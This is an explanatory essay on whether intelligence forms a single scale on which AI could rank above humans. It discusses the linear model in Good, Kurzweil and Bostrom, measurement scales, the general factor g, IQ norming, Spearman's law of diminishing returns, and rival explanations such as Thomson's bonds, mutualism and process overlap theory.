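# Is intelligence a single scale on which AI could rank above humans?

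## What it would mean for minds to lie on one scale

Intelligence is the everyday word for a family of abilities that includes learning, reasoning, planning and solving problems. People rank one another and animals by it, and since the first electronic computers they have also asked where machines would rank. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, warned in 1951 that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", and that humans as a species would then feel "greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019). Today people usually express this idea by saying that artificial intelligence (AI) is, or soon will be, smarter than humans.

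Because "smarter than" has the same grammar as "taller than", people can easily assume that intelligence works like height. Height is a single quantity that everyone has some amount of. Any two people can be compared by height, and if Anna is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, Anna must be taller than Carla. If intelligence works the same way, every mind, whether a person's, a crow's or a computer program's, has a place on a single line, and asking whether AI is above humans means comparing two positions on it. If intelligence works differently, AI could still be smarter than humans, but "smarter" would have to mean something other than higher on that line.

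### The linear picture

Much writing about the future of AI assumes that intelligence can be ranked on a single line. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this assumption the linear model of intelligence and reject it in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. On this model, narrow AI, which does one kind of task, perhaps far better than any person, is low on the line. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is at about the human level, and superintelligence is above it. They point out that talk of exponential growth in intelligence also assumes a single scale, since a growth curve needs a quantity on its vertical axis.

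An early version of this idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) says the main problem is to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a baby would then cost many times more, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would reach "the baby Newton and better". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The 1962 account requires minds to lie on a single scale, while the 1965 definition requires only that a machine surpass everyone at every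 intellectual activity.

In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) describes machines becoming more intelligent by becoming broader. In his account, narrow applications of computer intelligence extend to one activity after another until they cover all human knowledge and skill, including emotional and moral intelligence. He then puts numbers on what follows, with scientists 1,000 times more intelligent than today's, later a million times, and by the end of the century a nonbiological intelligence "trillions of trillions of times more powerful" than unaided human intelligence.

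*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) compares the scale to a railway on which human-level machine intelligence is one stop, the next is "just a short distance farther along the tracks", and the train may not even slow down at "Humanville Station". *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) reports a talk in which Bostrom said that most people picture a village idiot at one end of the scale and the physicist Ed Witten far away at the other. On Bostrom's own scale, AI starts at zero, reaches the level of a mouse and then a chimpanzee after many years of hard work, and then reaches the village idiot and Witten almost together. As part of his case, according to Amara's transcript of the talk, Bostrom compares Witten with Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 word-like symbols. He argues that their brains are basically the same, because the 250,000 generations since their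 last common ancestor were too few for complicated new machinery to evolve.

Neither Kurzweil nor Bostrom ranks a chess program above humans just because it wins at chess. Bostrom lists programs that beat the best humans at checkers, Othello, Scrabble and chess, but counts a chess engine as narrow because it can only play chess. A mind's position on the scale therefore summarizes its performance on many tasks, some above the human level and some below. Placing minds on one scale requires a rule for combining those performances into a single position.

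### Orders and scales

A few terms from mathematics and measurement theory help show what such a rule must do. A linear order is a ranking that compares any two items and never runs in a circle. The words in a dictionary form a linear order, though a word's place in it doesn't measure an amount of anything. Rock, paper and scissors do not form one, because rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock.

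A partial order compares some pairs and leaves others unranked. For example, we can rank one box above another if the other fits inside it. A packing crate then ranks above a shoebox. But a poster tube is too long for the shoebox, and the shoebox is too wide for the tube, so neither ranks above the other. They are not tied, either. If they were, a slightly larger shoebox would rank above the tube, but the tube would still be too long to fit inside it.

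Dominance is a partial order that applies directly to minds. One mind dominates another over a set of tasks if it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one. People looking for a flat use the same idea when they rule out any flat that is no better than some other on rent, size or distance from work, and worse on at least one. Good's 1965 definition is a dominance claim, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is close to one. So is the standard for "human-level" that Bostrom gives in the talk, which is the ability to do any job at least as well as an adult human. A machine meets this standard only when it draws level at the last remaining job. If machines keep the leads they already have, it will by then be well ahead at many other jobs, so it is unsurprising on this definition that AI would not stop at human level.

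Some scales show only who ranks above whom, while others also show by how much. An ordinal scale gives only order, like finishing places in a race, which don't show how far ahead the winner was. On an interval scale, differences are also meaningful. In Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A ratio scale has a true zero, so multiples are meaningful too. Twenty kilograms is twice as heavy as ten, and the ratio is the same in pounds.

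The claim that AI is smarter than humans needs only an ordinal scale. Bostrom's picture needs more than that, because it compares distances: the village idiot and Witten are close together relative to the stretch below them. Kurzweil's multiples need a ratio scale. In each case the extra structure seems to come from something other than intelligence. Good spaces the rungs of the ladder by cost, while Bostrom spaces the stations by years of research and amounts of evolutionary change.

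Kurzweil's multiples of human intelligence come from speed and computing capacity. Kurzweil writes that scientists who are 1,000 times more intelligent and work 1,000 times faster would live through a millennium in a year, and that if both factors were a million, an hour would bring a century of progress. Speed alone yields both results, since a thousand years is a millennium and a million hours is about 114 years. In another of Kurzweil's forecasts, as summarised by the research group AI Impacts, each year's new computing capacity is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. Here too, the quantity with a natural unit is computation, and Kurzweil grants that computer capacity is not the sole determinant of intelligence.

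Speed has a ratio scale, so multiples of speed make sense. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times the speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a bit sooner than one. For the quality of thinking, though, it is not obvious how to multiply by a factor, especially as there are several ways to improve it. Giving up the multiples would remove the linear picture's most striking numbers, but it would not affect the order of minds, if there is one.

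### Three minds and three tasks

Suppose that minds A, B and C take the same three tasks, with these scores out of 100:

| Mind | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 60 | 63.3 | 74 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 65 | 63 |
| C | 95 | 75 | 70 | 80 | 86 |

With equal weights, B beats A by 65 to 63.3. If Task 1 has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, A beats B by 74 to 63, even though neither mind has changed. If the weights are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, A comes out ahead exactly when 30*w*₁ is greater than 30*w*₂ + 5*w*₃, which means Task 1 must have more weight than Task 2 plus a sixth of the weight of Task 3. Whether A is smarter than B therefore depends on the weights. The scores don't determine those, so someone has to choose them based on what the comparison is for.

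C, however, leads A by 5, 35 and 10 points and B by 35, 5 and 5, so it comes first under any positive weights. In general, if one mind dominates another, it ranks higher under any positive weights. If each of two minds leads on some task, either can be ranked higher by putting nearly all the weight on a task where it leads. It is therefore worth checking whether a claim of superiority depends on the weights.

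Averaging also assumes that a point on one task is worth a fixed number of points on another, which makes no sense if the scores give only order. Suppose that the Task 1 scores give only order, so that 50, 90 and 95 would describe the results for B, A and C as well as 60, 90 and 95 do. With the new scores, B's equal-weight average drops from 65 to 61.7 while A's stays at 63.3. A now ranks above B, although nobody's performance has changed, and C still dominates both.

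Counting the tasks on which one mind beats another, instead of adding up their scores, avoids the problem of units but can fail to rank three or more minds. Google DeepMind, in a sentence that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, describes AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". That threshold is usable for a single comparison. But suppose three minds take the same three tasks, and D scores (3, 1, 2), E scores (2, 3, 1) and F scores (1, 2, 3). D beats E on two tasks, E beats F on two, and F beats D on two, so "better at most tasks" puts them in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, and gives no ranking.

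Dominance is never circular, but it holds only over a given list of tasks. If we add a fourth task on which A scores 80 and C scores 30, C no longer dominates A. Kurzweil complains that as long as AI falls short in any area, sceptics will point to that area as a bastion of permanent human superiority. The sceptics would have to defend the claim that the superiority is permanent. But if ranking above humans means strictly dominating them, AI does not rank above humans while it falls short in even one area, however many others it leads in.

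A looser reading of "one scale" may be enough for some purposes. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* (2025), a forum post, argues against drawing humans and AI on one line. A commenter on the post agrees that AI abilities are uneven, but expects AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, in which case the drawing works reasonably well. The commenter therefore expects only a short period in which the ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets.

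### Three questions about rank

People who argue over whether intelligence is "one thing" often confuse questions that have separate answers. One question, which concerns only humans, is whether they differ from one another along one main dimension, so that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest. The evidence consists of correlations between people's test scores, and the models and experiments psychologists use to try to explain them.

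Even if a single scale ranked humans well, it might not rank different kinds of mind. People with long arms tend to have long legs, so "body size" sums up human bodies rather well, but it is little help in comparing a person with a snake. To find out whether humans, crows and AI systems fit into one order, or whether only a few can be ranked because one is at least as good as another at everything, researchers can draw on tests of animals, statistics of AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models), direct comparisons of humans with AI, and formal definitions of intelligence meant to cover any possible agent.

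A mind higher in such an order would not automatically matter more morally than one lower down. C outscores A on everything, but it does not follow that A's suffering counts for less. That conclusion requires a moral argument about what gives a being's interests a claim on others. History is also relevant, because people have ranked minds before and have treated one another according to the ranking.

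## Correlations between people's test scores and the general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look very different. Psychologists measure this tendency with correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship between them, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. If all mental tests correlated at 1, every test would put people in the same order, so the weight given to each test wouldn't affect the ranking. If they all correlated at 0, we could learn little from a single ranking about how anyone did on a particular test. The actual correlations are between 0 and 1, and most are well above 0.

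### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman was the first to build a theory on these correlations. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Spearman studied 123 people: 60 children at a village school in Berkshire, 37 boys at a preparatory school that mainly trained pupils for Harrow, and 26 adults. He tested their senses by asking which of two tones was higher, which of two cards was darker or which of two weights was heavier, and looked for the smallest difference each person could judge correctly about eight times out of ten. To measure intelligence, he used exam results, teachers' opinions of who was bright and, in the village, the two oldest children's separate rankings of their schoolmates for "sharpness and common sense out of school".

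Among the 24 oldest village children, all nine correlations between a sense and a rating of intelligence were positive. The smallest was 0.25 and the average 0.38. The preparatory school gave better data:

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
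| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, a pattern that psychologists now call the positive manifold. Boys who were good at classics also tended to be good at French, as one might expect. More surprisingly, they tended to be better at hearing which of two tones was higher, and this skill correlated more strongly with classics than with music. But the pitch figures come from only 22 boys, because Spearman left out the 11 who were not taking music lessons.

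Errors of measurement weaken correlations, so Spearman corrected for them by dividing the observed correlation between two groups of measures by the square root of the product of the average correlations within each group. For the village children this is 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), which is just over 1. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but Spearman averaged the result with those of a second formula, got almost exactly 1, and concluded that whatever the intelligence ratings had in common was the same as whatever the senses had in common. This is a lot to conclude from 24 children. If the 0.25 had been 0.35, the first formula would have given 0.87.

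Spearman concluded that all intellectual activities share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)", while each also draws on something specific to itself. He left open what the shared function was. He also reported an exception, in which similar subjects shared more than the general function could explain. Two Latin exercises had something in common that two French exercises lacked, and the same was true of the French pair relative to the Latin.

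### Extracting a general factor

The general factor, written *g*, is the single dimension that best summarises a positive manifold. Factor analysis is a family of methods for inferring such dimensions from the correlations between test scores.

Suppose that each person has some level of *g*, and that the score on test *i* is

*z*ᵢ = λᵢ*g* + *s*ᵢ

Here λᵢ is the test's loading, or how strongly the test reflects *g*, and *s*ᵢ is everything specific to that test, including luck on the day. We scale the scores and *g* to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 1, and we assume the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another. The correlation between two tests is then the average product of their scores. If we multiply out *z*₁*z*₂, every term that contains a specific part averages to 0, and λ₁λ₂*g*² averages to λ₁λ₂, so the correlation is the product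 of the two tests' loadings.

Take four imaginary tests with loadings of 0.8 for analogies, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for block patterns and 0.5 for remembering digits. Their six correlations must then be:

| | Arithmetic | Block patterns | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Block patterns | | | 0.30 |

A researcher sees only this table and has to find the loadings. The first step is to check whether one factor is enough. We can split four tests into two pairs in three ways, and for each split we multiply the two correlations:

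- 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168
- 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products are equal because each one multiplies the same four loadings. Spearman called the difference between two such products a tetrad difference. If one factor explains all the correlations, every tetrad difference is zero. In his own data, these differences are fairly close to zero. For French, English, mathematics and music, the three products are 0.342, 0.342 and 0.365.

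The second step is to calculate the loadings. Multiplying the correlation of analogies with arithmetic (0.56) by its correlation with block patterns (0.48), then dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and block patterns (0.42), gives 0.64. This is the square of the loading of analogies, so the loading is 0.8. Dividing the rest of the top row by 0.8 gives the loadings of the other three tests, which are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. Real correlations don't fit this neatly, so software searches for the loadings that reproduce the whole table with the smallest errors.

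The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in people's scores that *g* accounts for. The four shares here are 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent, which average 43.5 percent. This is typical of real tests, where *g* usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance. For example, in a Scottish sample that took the eleven subtests of a widely used adult intelligence test, the loadings ranged from 0.48 for a speeded copying task to 0.83 for vocabulary, and the squares of all eleven averaged 48 percent.

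The loadings also provide the weights needed to rank minds, so nobody has to decide how important each ability is. The best estimate of a person's *g* from these four tests gives about 43 percent of the weight to analogies, 26 to arithmetic, 18 to block patterns and 13 to digits. But a high weight means that a test varies together with the other tests in the set, not that the ability it measures matters more. The estimate correlates at about 0.89 with *g* itself, short of a perfect 1, because four scores cannot determine five unknowns (*g* and the four specific parts).

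If scores follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the one with more *g* will do better at analogies about 80 percent of the time and better at digits about 67 percent of the time. In about 35 percent of such pairs, one person outscores the other on all four tests, compared with 12.5 percent if the tests were unrelated. In the other 65 percent, each person leads on at least one test, so who ranks higher depends on how the tests are weighted.

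### Broad abilities below *g*

Spearman's simplest theory, with one general factor and otherwise only specific ones, didn't last. The psychologist Cyril Burt collected more data and found tetrad differences that were clearly not zero. For example, suppose the correlation between block patterns and digits were 0.45 instead of 0.30. The first product would rise to 0.252 while the other two stayed at 0.168. The natural explanation would be that these two tests share something that the others lack. Spearman at first replied that such tests were too similar to count as separate, but by 1927 he had reluctantly accepted "group factors" that affect some tests and not others.

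The most thorough later survey is *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993), in which the psychologist John B. Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test data. He arranged the results in a three-level hierarchy. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as reading speed. These cluster into a handful of broad abilities, including fluid intelligence (reasoning about unfamiliar problems) and crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill in applying it). The broad abilities also correlate with one another, and a factor analysis of those correlations gives *g* at the top. Many psychologists now use a version of this hierarchy that combines Carroll's work with that of Raymond Cattell and John Horn, as *More than just 1 g* describes.

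When tests are varied enough, people's order on *g* hardly depends on which ones the researcher picks, at least among tests of the kind psychologists tend to write. In 2004, the psychologist Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave 436 adults three different sets of tests and extracted *g* from each. The three versions correlated at 0.99 or higher. They repeated the study in 2008 with five sets of tests and 500 Dutch seamen, and the correlations were at least 0.95 except for those involving one set, which consisted of just four similar puzzles. A test's loading does depend somewhat on the other tests in the set, and a set made up mostly of vocabulary tests would yield a rather verbal *g*.

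Humans differ along one main dimension, *g*, in the sense that no other accounts for nearly as much of the variation in their test scores. But half or more of the variation on a typical test has other sources. Psychologists also disagree about whether *g* causes good performance or only summarizes it.

### How test makers construct IQ scores

An IQ score usually correlates above 0.95 with an estimate of *g* from the same tests, so people often treat the two as the same thing. An IQ is a rank among people, converted to a position on a bell curve. The test makers first give the test to a norm sample, a group chosen to represent the population at each age. They rank the members of an age group by their results and then assign scores so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 15. In outline, someone who ranks *R*th from the bottom in a group of *N* people gets

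IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹((*R* − 0.5) / *N*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of the population into a number of standard deviations above or below the mean. A person who ranks 841st from the bottom out of 1,000 gets 115, and one who ranks 977th gets 130.

Test makers choose to fit IQ scores to a bell curve, so the scores would form one whatever the raw results looked like. The step from 100 to 115 equals the step from 115 to 130 in standard deviations, but the procedure doesn't show that the two steps are equal amounts of intelligence. The scale also has no true zero, so a person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. And because people are scored against others of the same age, an eight-year-old and an adult can both score 120 with very different abilities.

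The size of the norm sample also limits the highest score the procedure can give. Whoever comes first among 1,000 people gets about 149, whether they beat the runner-up by one question or fifty. If the norm sample were all eight billion people on Earth, the highest score would be just under 200. Higher numbers wouldn't correspond to any rank among humans, so an "IQ of 1,000" would need some other definition.

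### What *g* predicts about school and work

One reason to take *g* seriously is that it predicts more than performance on intelligence tests. It accounts for more than half of the variation in pupils' scores on standardised achievement tests, and more than a quarter of the variation in their school grades. The figure for grades is probably stronger evidence, because achievement tests are rather like intelligence tests.

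Psychologists have sharply lowered their estimates of the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance. The best-known estimate, which Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published in 1998, was 0.51. It depended on a correction for range restriction. Employers can measure the performance only of people they hired. If they hired the high scorers, those people's scores are bunched together, and the correlation looks weaker than it would among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had often adjusted it too much, and arrived at 0.31 from the same era's data. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, a follow-up by Sackett's group, describes the problem as "previously unnoticed flaws" in how researchers had applied the correction. According to the Society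 for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, in *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, the revision suggests that structured interviews may predict performance better than ability tests.

Newer data give an even lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) combines 153 samples from this century, covering 40,740 people, and finds an observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. Some critics think it is premature to drop the older figures, because the new ones depend on judgement calls about when to correct. If we again assume bell curves and compare two workers picked at random, the one with more *g* does the job better about 67 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.51, and about 57 percent of the time with 0.22.

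These revisions don't change the correlations between mental tests, but they make it harder to use *g* as a stand-in for being good at things in general.

### Weaker correlations at higher ability

In 1927 Spearman proposed a law of diminishing returns, also called ability differentiation: the higher people's ability, the weaker the correlations between their different abilities, and the less *g* accounts for. He had compared children who had special educational needs and children who didn't, and found that test scores correlated less strongly among those who didn't. This complicates the idea of a scale that continues above humans.

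*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance and variance* gives an example from a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided the children into high and low scorers on a test of verbal reasoning and analysed their results on seven other tests. One dimension accounted for 43.6 percent of the differences in those results among the low scorers and 36.2 percent among the high scorers.

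Reviews mostly support Spearman's law of diminishing returns, which holds that people's scores on different tests correlate less strongly at higher levels of ability. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, analysed 408 studies spanning a hundred years and found that both correlations and *g* loadings fall as ability rises. *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) reviews only methodologically sound work, covering 51 studies with 264,300 participants, and most of the results support the law in both children and adults. *General Intelligence Contributions to Cognitive Performance Across Ability Levels and Age* pools the individual results of 42,207 German children and adolescents and also finds lower loadings at higher ability, though the effect is small.

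Newer studies avoid splitting people into two groups. In *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* (2025), Bardach, Kalinowski and Bailey followed 17,979 American children from kindergarten to fifth grade. They added a term for *g* squared to the usual model, so that an extra unit of *g* could raise test scores less at the top than at the bottom. Of their 34 estimates, 26 showed diminishing returns, two showed the opposite and six showed no clear effect. In *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025), Breit, Brunner and colleagues found diminishing returns at every age in 4,129 Germans, with an especially large effect in young adults. *Why a single IQ score may not capture your true brainpower* (Petrova, 2026) reports their suggestion that psychologists use different margins of error for different ages and levels of ability, since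 a single score describes very able people less well.

There is also evidence against the law. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at seven, nine and ten. The main dimension explained more of the variation in scores among the less able children at every age, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Hartung, Doebler and colleagues (2018), in *Dedifferentiation and differentiation of intelligence in adults across age*, found that fluid and crystallized intelligence were no less closely related in people with more years of education. This evidence is limited because years of education are only a rough guide to ability.

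The tests themselves may produce the effect. If a test has many easy questions and few hard ones, able people's scores bunch together, and the correlations among them shrink even if their abilities are as closely related as anyone else's. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* (Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues, 2021) simulated one set of scores that obeyed Spearman's law of diminishing returns (SLODR) and two that only appeared to, one because of the mix of questions and the other because of who took the test. A standard modern method could not clearly distinguish them. Illness, low motivation or trouble with the language could have a similar effect. *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) simulated people held back by such problems to different degrees, and this was enough to make *g* look stronger among low scorers.

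The underlying problem is that test scores may be only ordinal. Korneev and colleagues point out that small changes to the spacing of such a scale can create the effect or hide it. The law probably holds as a modest tendency for the tests in common use. It is hard to say whether it would also hold on a scale whose units were equal amounts of ability, because nobody has such a scale.

Among people, position on the scale seems to become somewhat less predictive of particular abilities as we go up. Even a modest tendency of this kind is a problem for anyone who wants to extend the scale beyond humans, because Bostrom's line from the village idiot to Ed Witten and beyond is most useful if we can predict what a mind can do from its position. There are no test-takers beyond the most able humans, so we can't simply assume that abilities would still correlate with *g* there. The correlations might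 weaken further, or the trend might stop.

### What differences between people leave out

All of this evidence is about differences between people within one population. If a thousand exact copies of one person took the same tests, their scores would differ only by luck. The correlations between tests would be near zero and there would be no general factor, although each copy could still reason as well as the original. Because *g* depends on differences between people, we can use it only to describe where a person stands relative to others, and it makes no sense to ask how much of one person's mind consists of *g*.

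For the same reason, *g* doesn't capture abilities that nearly everyone has. Almost all adults can follow a simple conversation or find their way around a cluttered kitchen. These abilities are impressive, but people differ so little in them that they barely affect the correlations, and test makers have little reason to include them. A machine could therefore match the top scorers on every subtest of an IQ test and still be unable to do things that almost any adult can do.

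The correlations also do not show how a mind works. Abilities that correlate across people may come from one mechanism or many, and training one ability need not improve the others. Arm length and leg length, for example, correlate across people, but surgery that lengthened a person's arms would not lengthen their legs.

*g* has no unit that carries over from one kind of mind to another. Its zero is the average of the group that took the tests, and its unit is that group's standard deviation. We could give a set of tests to a thousand crows and might find a positive manifold among them too. A crow one standard deviation above the crow average would then have the same score as a person one standard deviation above the human average, but we couldn't infer from this which was more intelligent. An AI system that scores 130 on a human IQ test got as many questions right as a person near the top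 2 percent. For a person, that score is also evidence about many abilities the test left out, because those abilities correlate with the score among people. We can't learn from the human data whether they also do so among AI systems.

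## Rival explanations of the general factor, and theories of several intelligences

Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, point out that if every correlation in a set of test scores is positive, it is mathematically necessary that factor analysis will yield a general factor on which every test loads positively. Saying that people do well on many tests because they have a lot of *g* therefore only restates that the scores correlate positively (the positive manifold), unless *g* stands for something in the mind or brain that causes those correlations. Psychologists have offered four main explanations of the correlations, three of which don't involve a general ability.

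### A single cause

The simplest explanation is that people differ in one thing that every mental task relies on. Spearman thought of it as mental energy. Later candidates include mental processing speed, working memory capacity (how much information we can hold in mind while using it), brain size and the efficiency of the brain's signalling. On this view, people with more of this one thing do better at every mental task, and the tests that rely on it most have the highest loadings on the general factor.

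The cause of the general factor need not be an ability. Arthur Jensen, probably the best-known defender of *g* after Spearman, denied that it was a mental process like memory or perception, and suggested that it reflected how fast such processes run. Similarly, a faster processor speeds up all of a computer's programs without being a program itself.

So far, no candidate accounts for much of *g*. According to Kovacs and Conway, the integrity of the brain's white matter, which carries signals between regions, explains about 10 percent of the variation. Tredoux's *A Gaggle of g's* (2025) gives a correlation of about 0.4 between brain size and intelligence, which would explain 16 percent. A large 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.24, which would explain about 6 percent. Several modest causes might add up to *g*, but *g* would then not be a single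 thing.

### Thomson's bonds

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear without a general cause. In *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, Thomson (1916) used dice to make up the scores of 36 imaginary boys on ten imaginary tests. Of the 145 dice for each boy, 109 counted towards only one test, and the other 36 counted towards several tests but never more than five. For example, one test used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5 / √(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson then applied Spearman's criterion for a general factor, on which a perfect result is 1, and got an average of 1.04.

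Spearman objected that Thomson had arranged the dice to get this result. Thomson agreed that the arrangement was not random, but replied that Spearman's criterion should have shown that there was no general factor, and hadn't. Thomson's later versions needed no special arrangement, because each test took a random sample from a large pool of "bonds", small elements of the mind that might be inherited or learned. He never committed himself to what the bonds were.

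Suppose there are *N* bonds, that they vary independently from person to person and by the same amount, and that a test score is the sum of the bonds the test samples. If one test samples a share *p* of the bonds and another samples a share *q*, they will have about *pqN* bonds in common. Only the shared bonds make the scores vary together, so the expected correlation is

*pqN* / √(*pN* × *qN*) = √(*pq*)

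The four imaginary tests from the previous section had loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If they instead sample 64, 49, 36 and 25 percent of the bonds, we get exactly the same correlations:

| Pair of tests | One general factor | Independent bonds |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies, arithmetic | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56 |
| Analogies, block patterns | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | √(0.64 × 0.36) = 0.48 |
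| Analogies, digits | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | √(0.64 × 0.25) = 0.40 |
| Arithmetic, block patterns | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | √(0.49 × 0.36) = 0.42 |
| Arithmetic, digits | 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 | √(0.49 × 0.25) = 0.35 |
| Block patterns, digits | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | √(0.36 × 0.25) = 0.30 |

With a pool of 10,000 bonds, the actual overlaps would usually give correlations within about 0.01 of these. Only about 3 percent of the bonds would belong to all four tests. So the same table is consistent with one general ability or with none, and no amount of data of this kind would settle the matter. Thomson therefore warned readers not to conclude "hastily and illogically" that general ability was a fiction.

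*Measuring mental capacity*, a 2013 paper on fitting the bonds model to data, also describes the two models as statistically indistinguishable, although they imply very different things about the brain. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), suggests looking beyond correlations. A factor model with fewer factors than tests requires people's expected scores to lie on a flat surface within the space of possible scores, while a model with many bonds does not. Shalizi presents this as an idea still to be worked out, and measurement error would make it hard to apply.

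Tredoux objects that the bonds model only divides general ability into small pieces, rather than getting rid of it, because any bond can help with any test. The algebra gives this objection some support. A test that samples a share *p* of the bonds correlates at √*p* with the total of all the bonds, so analogies correlate at 0.8 with the total, exactly their loading on *g*. The total therefore does everything that *g* does in the statistics. But two people can have the same total without having anything in particular in common, because their sets of bonds can be very different.

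*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, summarises more practical problems that Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised. Some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test would presumably sample few bonds. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem to need many of the same bonds, yet the two tests correlate only modestly.

### Abilities that help one another grow

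Van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in 2006. Abilities start out unrelated in early childhood, but then each helps the others develop. A child with a better short-term memory finds it easier to learn good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of memory. The model comes from ecology, where biologists use similar equations for species that benefit from one another's presence. If *x*ᵢ is the level of ability *i*, it grows at the rate

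d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢΣ*M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

Here *a*ᵢ sets the speed of growth, *K*ᵢ is the limit that the ability would reach alone, and *M*ᵢⱼ is how much ability *j* helps ability *i*. The sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ*M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus some help from the rest.

In their main simulation, a thousand imaginary people had 16 abilities each. The limits were independent, so a high limit for one ability indicated nothing about the others, and every *M*ᵢⱼ was 0.05. Solving the equations for this case gives

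*x*ᵢ = (*K*ᵢ + 0.2 × the sum of all 16 limits) / 1.05

If a person's limit for one ability is one unit higher, that ability ends up 1.14 units higher and each of the other 15 ends up 0.19 higher. These small benefits are enough to make any two abilities correlate at 0.51, and a single general factor fits the simulated scores well.

The positive manifold didn't depend on the links being equal, and it still appeared when nearly a fifth of them were harmful. When abilities helped others in their own group more than those outside it, the simulation produced broad abilities with *g* above them, as in Carroll's hierarchy. In this model, one person might have a high *g* because of an exceptional memory and another because of a gift for language.

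### A shared bottleneck

Process overlap theory, which Kovacs and Conway introduced in 2016, starts from the reasons people get test questions wrong. Answering a question about words takes verbal skills, and rotating a shape in the mind takes spatial ones. Both also take executive processes, such as keeping attention on the task, holding the goal in mind and ignoring distractions. A person who loses track of the question will get it wrong even if they have a large vocabulary.

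In a simplified version of the idea, a correct answer needs an executive step and a specialised step, and the chance of a correct answer is the chance of success at one multiplied by the chance of success at the other. Someone who succeeds at 90 percent of verbal steps, 60 percent of spatial steps and 50 percent of executive steps will score 45 percent on the verbal test and 30 percent on the spatial one. If the same person succeeded at 95 percent of executive steps, the scores would be about 86 and 57 percent. The gap between the scores almost doubles because the specialised skills now matter more.

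This explains why correlations weaken at higher ability. Among people with weak executive processes, the bottleneck limits every score, so the scores rise and fall together. Kovacs and Conway (2019) also use the bottleneck to explain why people's worst performances on a task predict *g* better than their best ones do, and why recalling digits in reverse order, which takes more mental control, correlates with *g* more strongly than repeating them in the order given.

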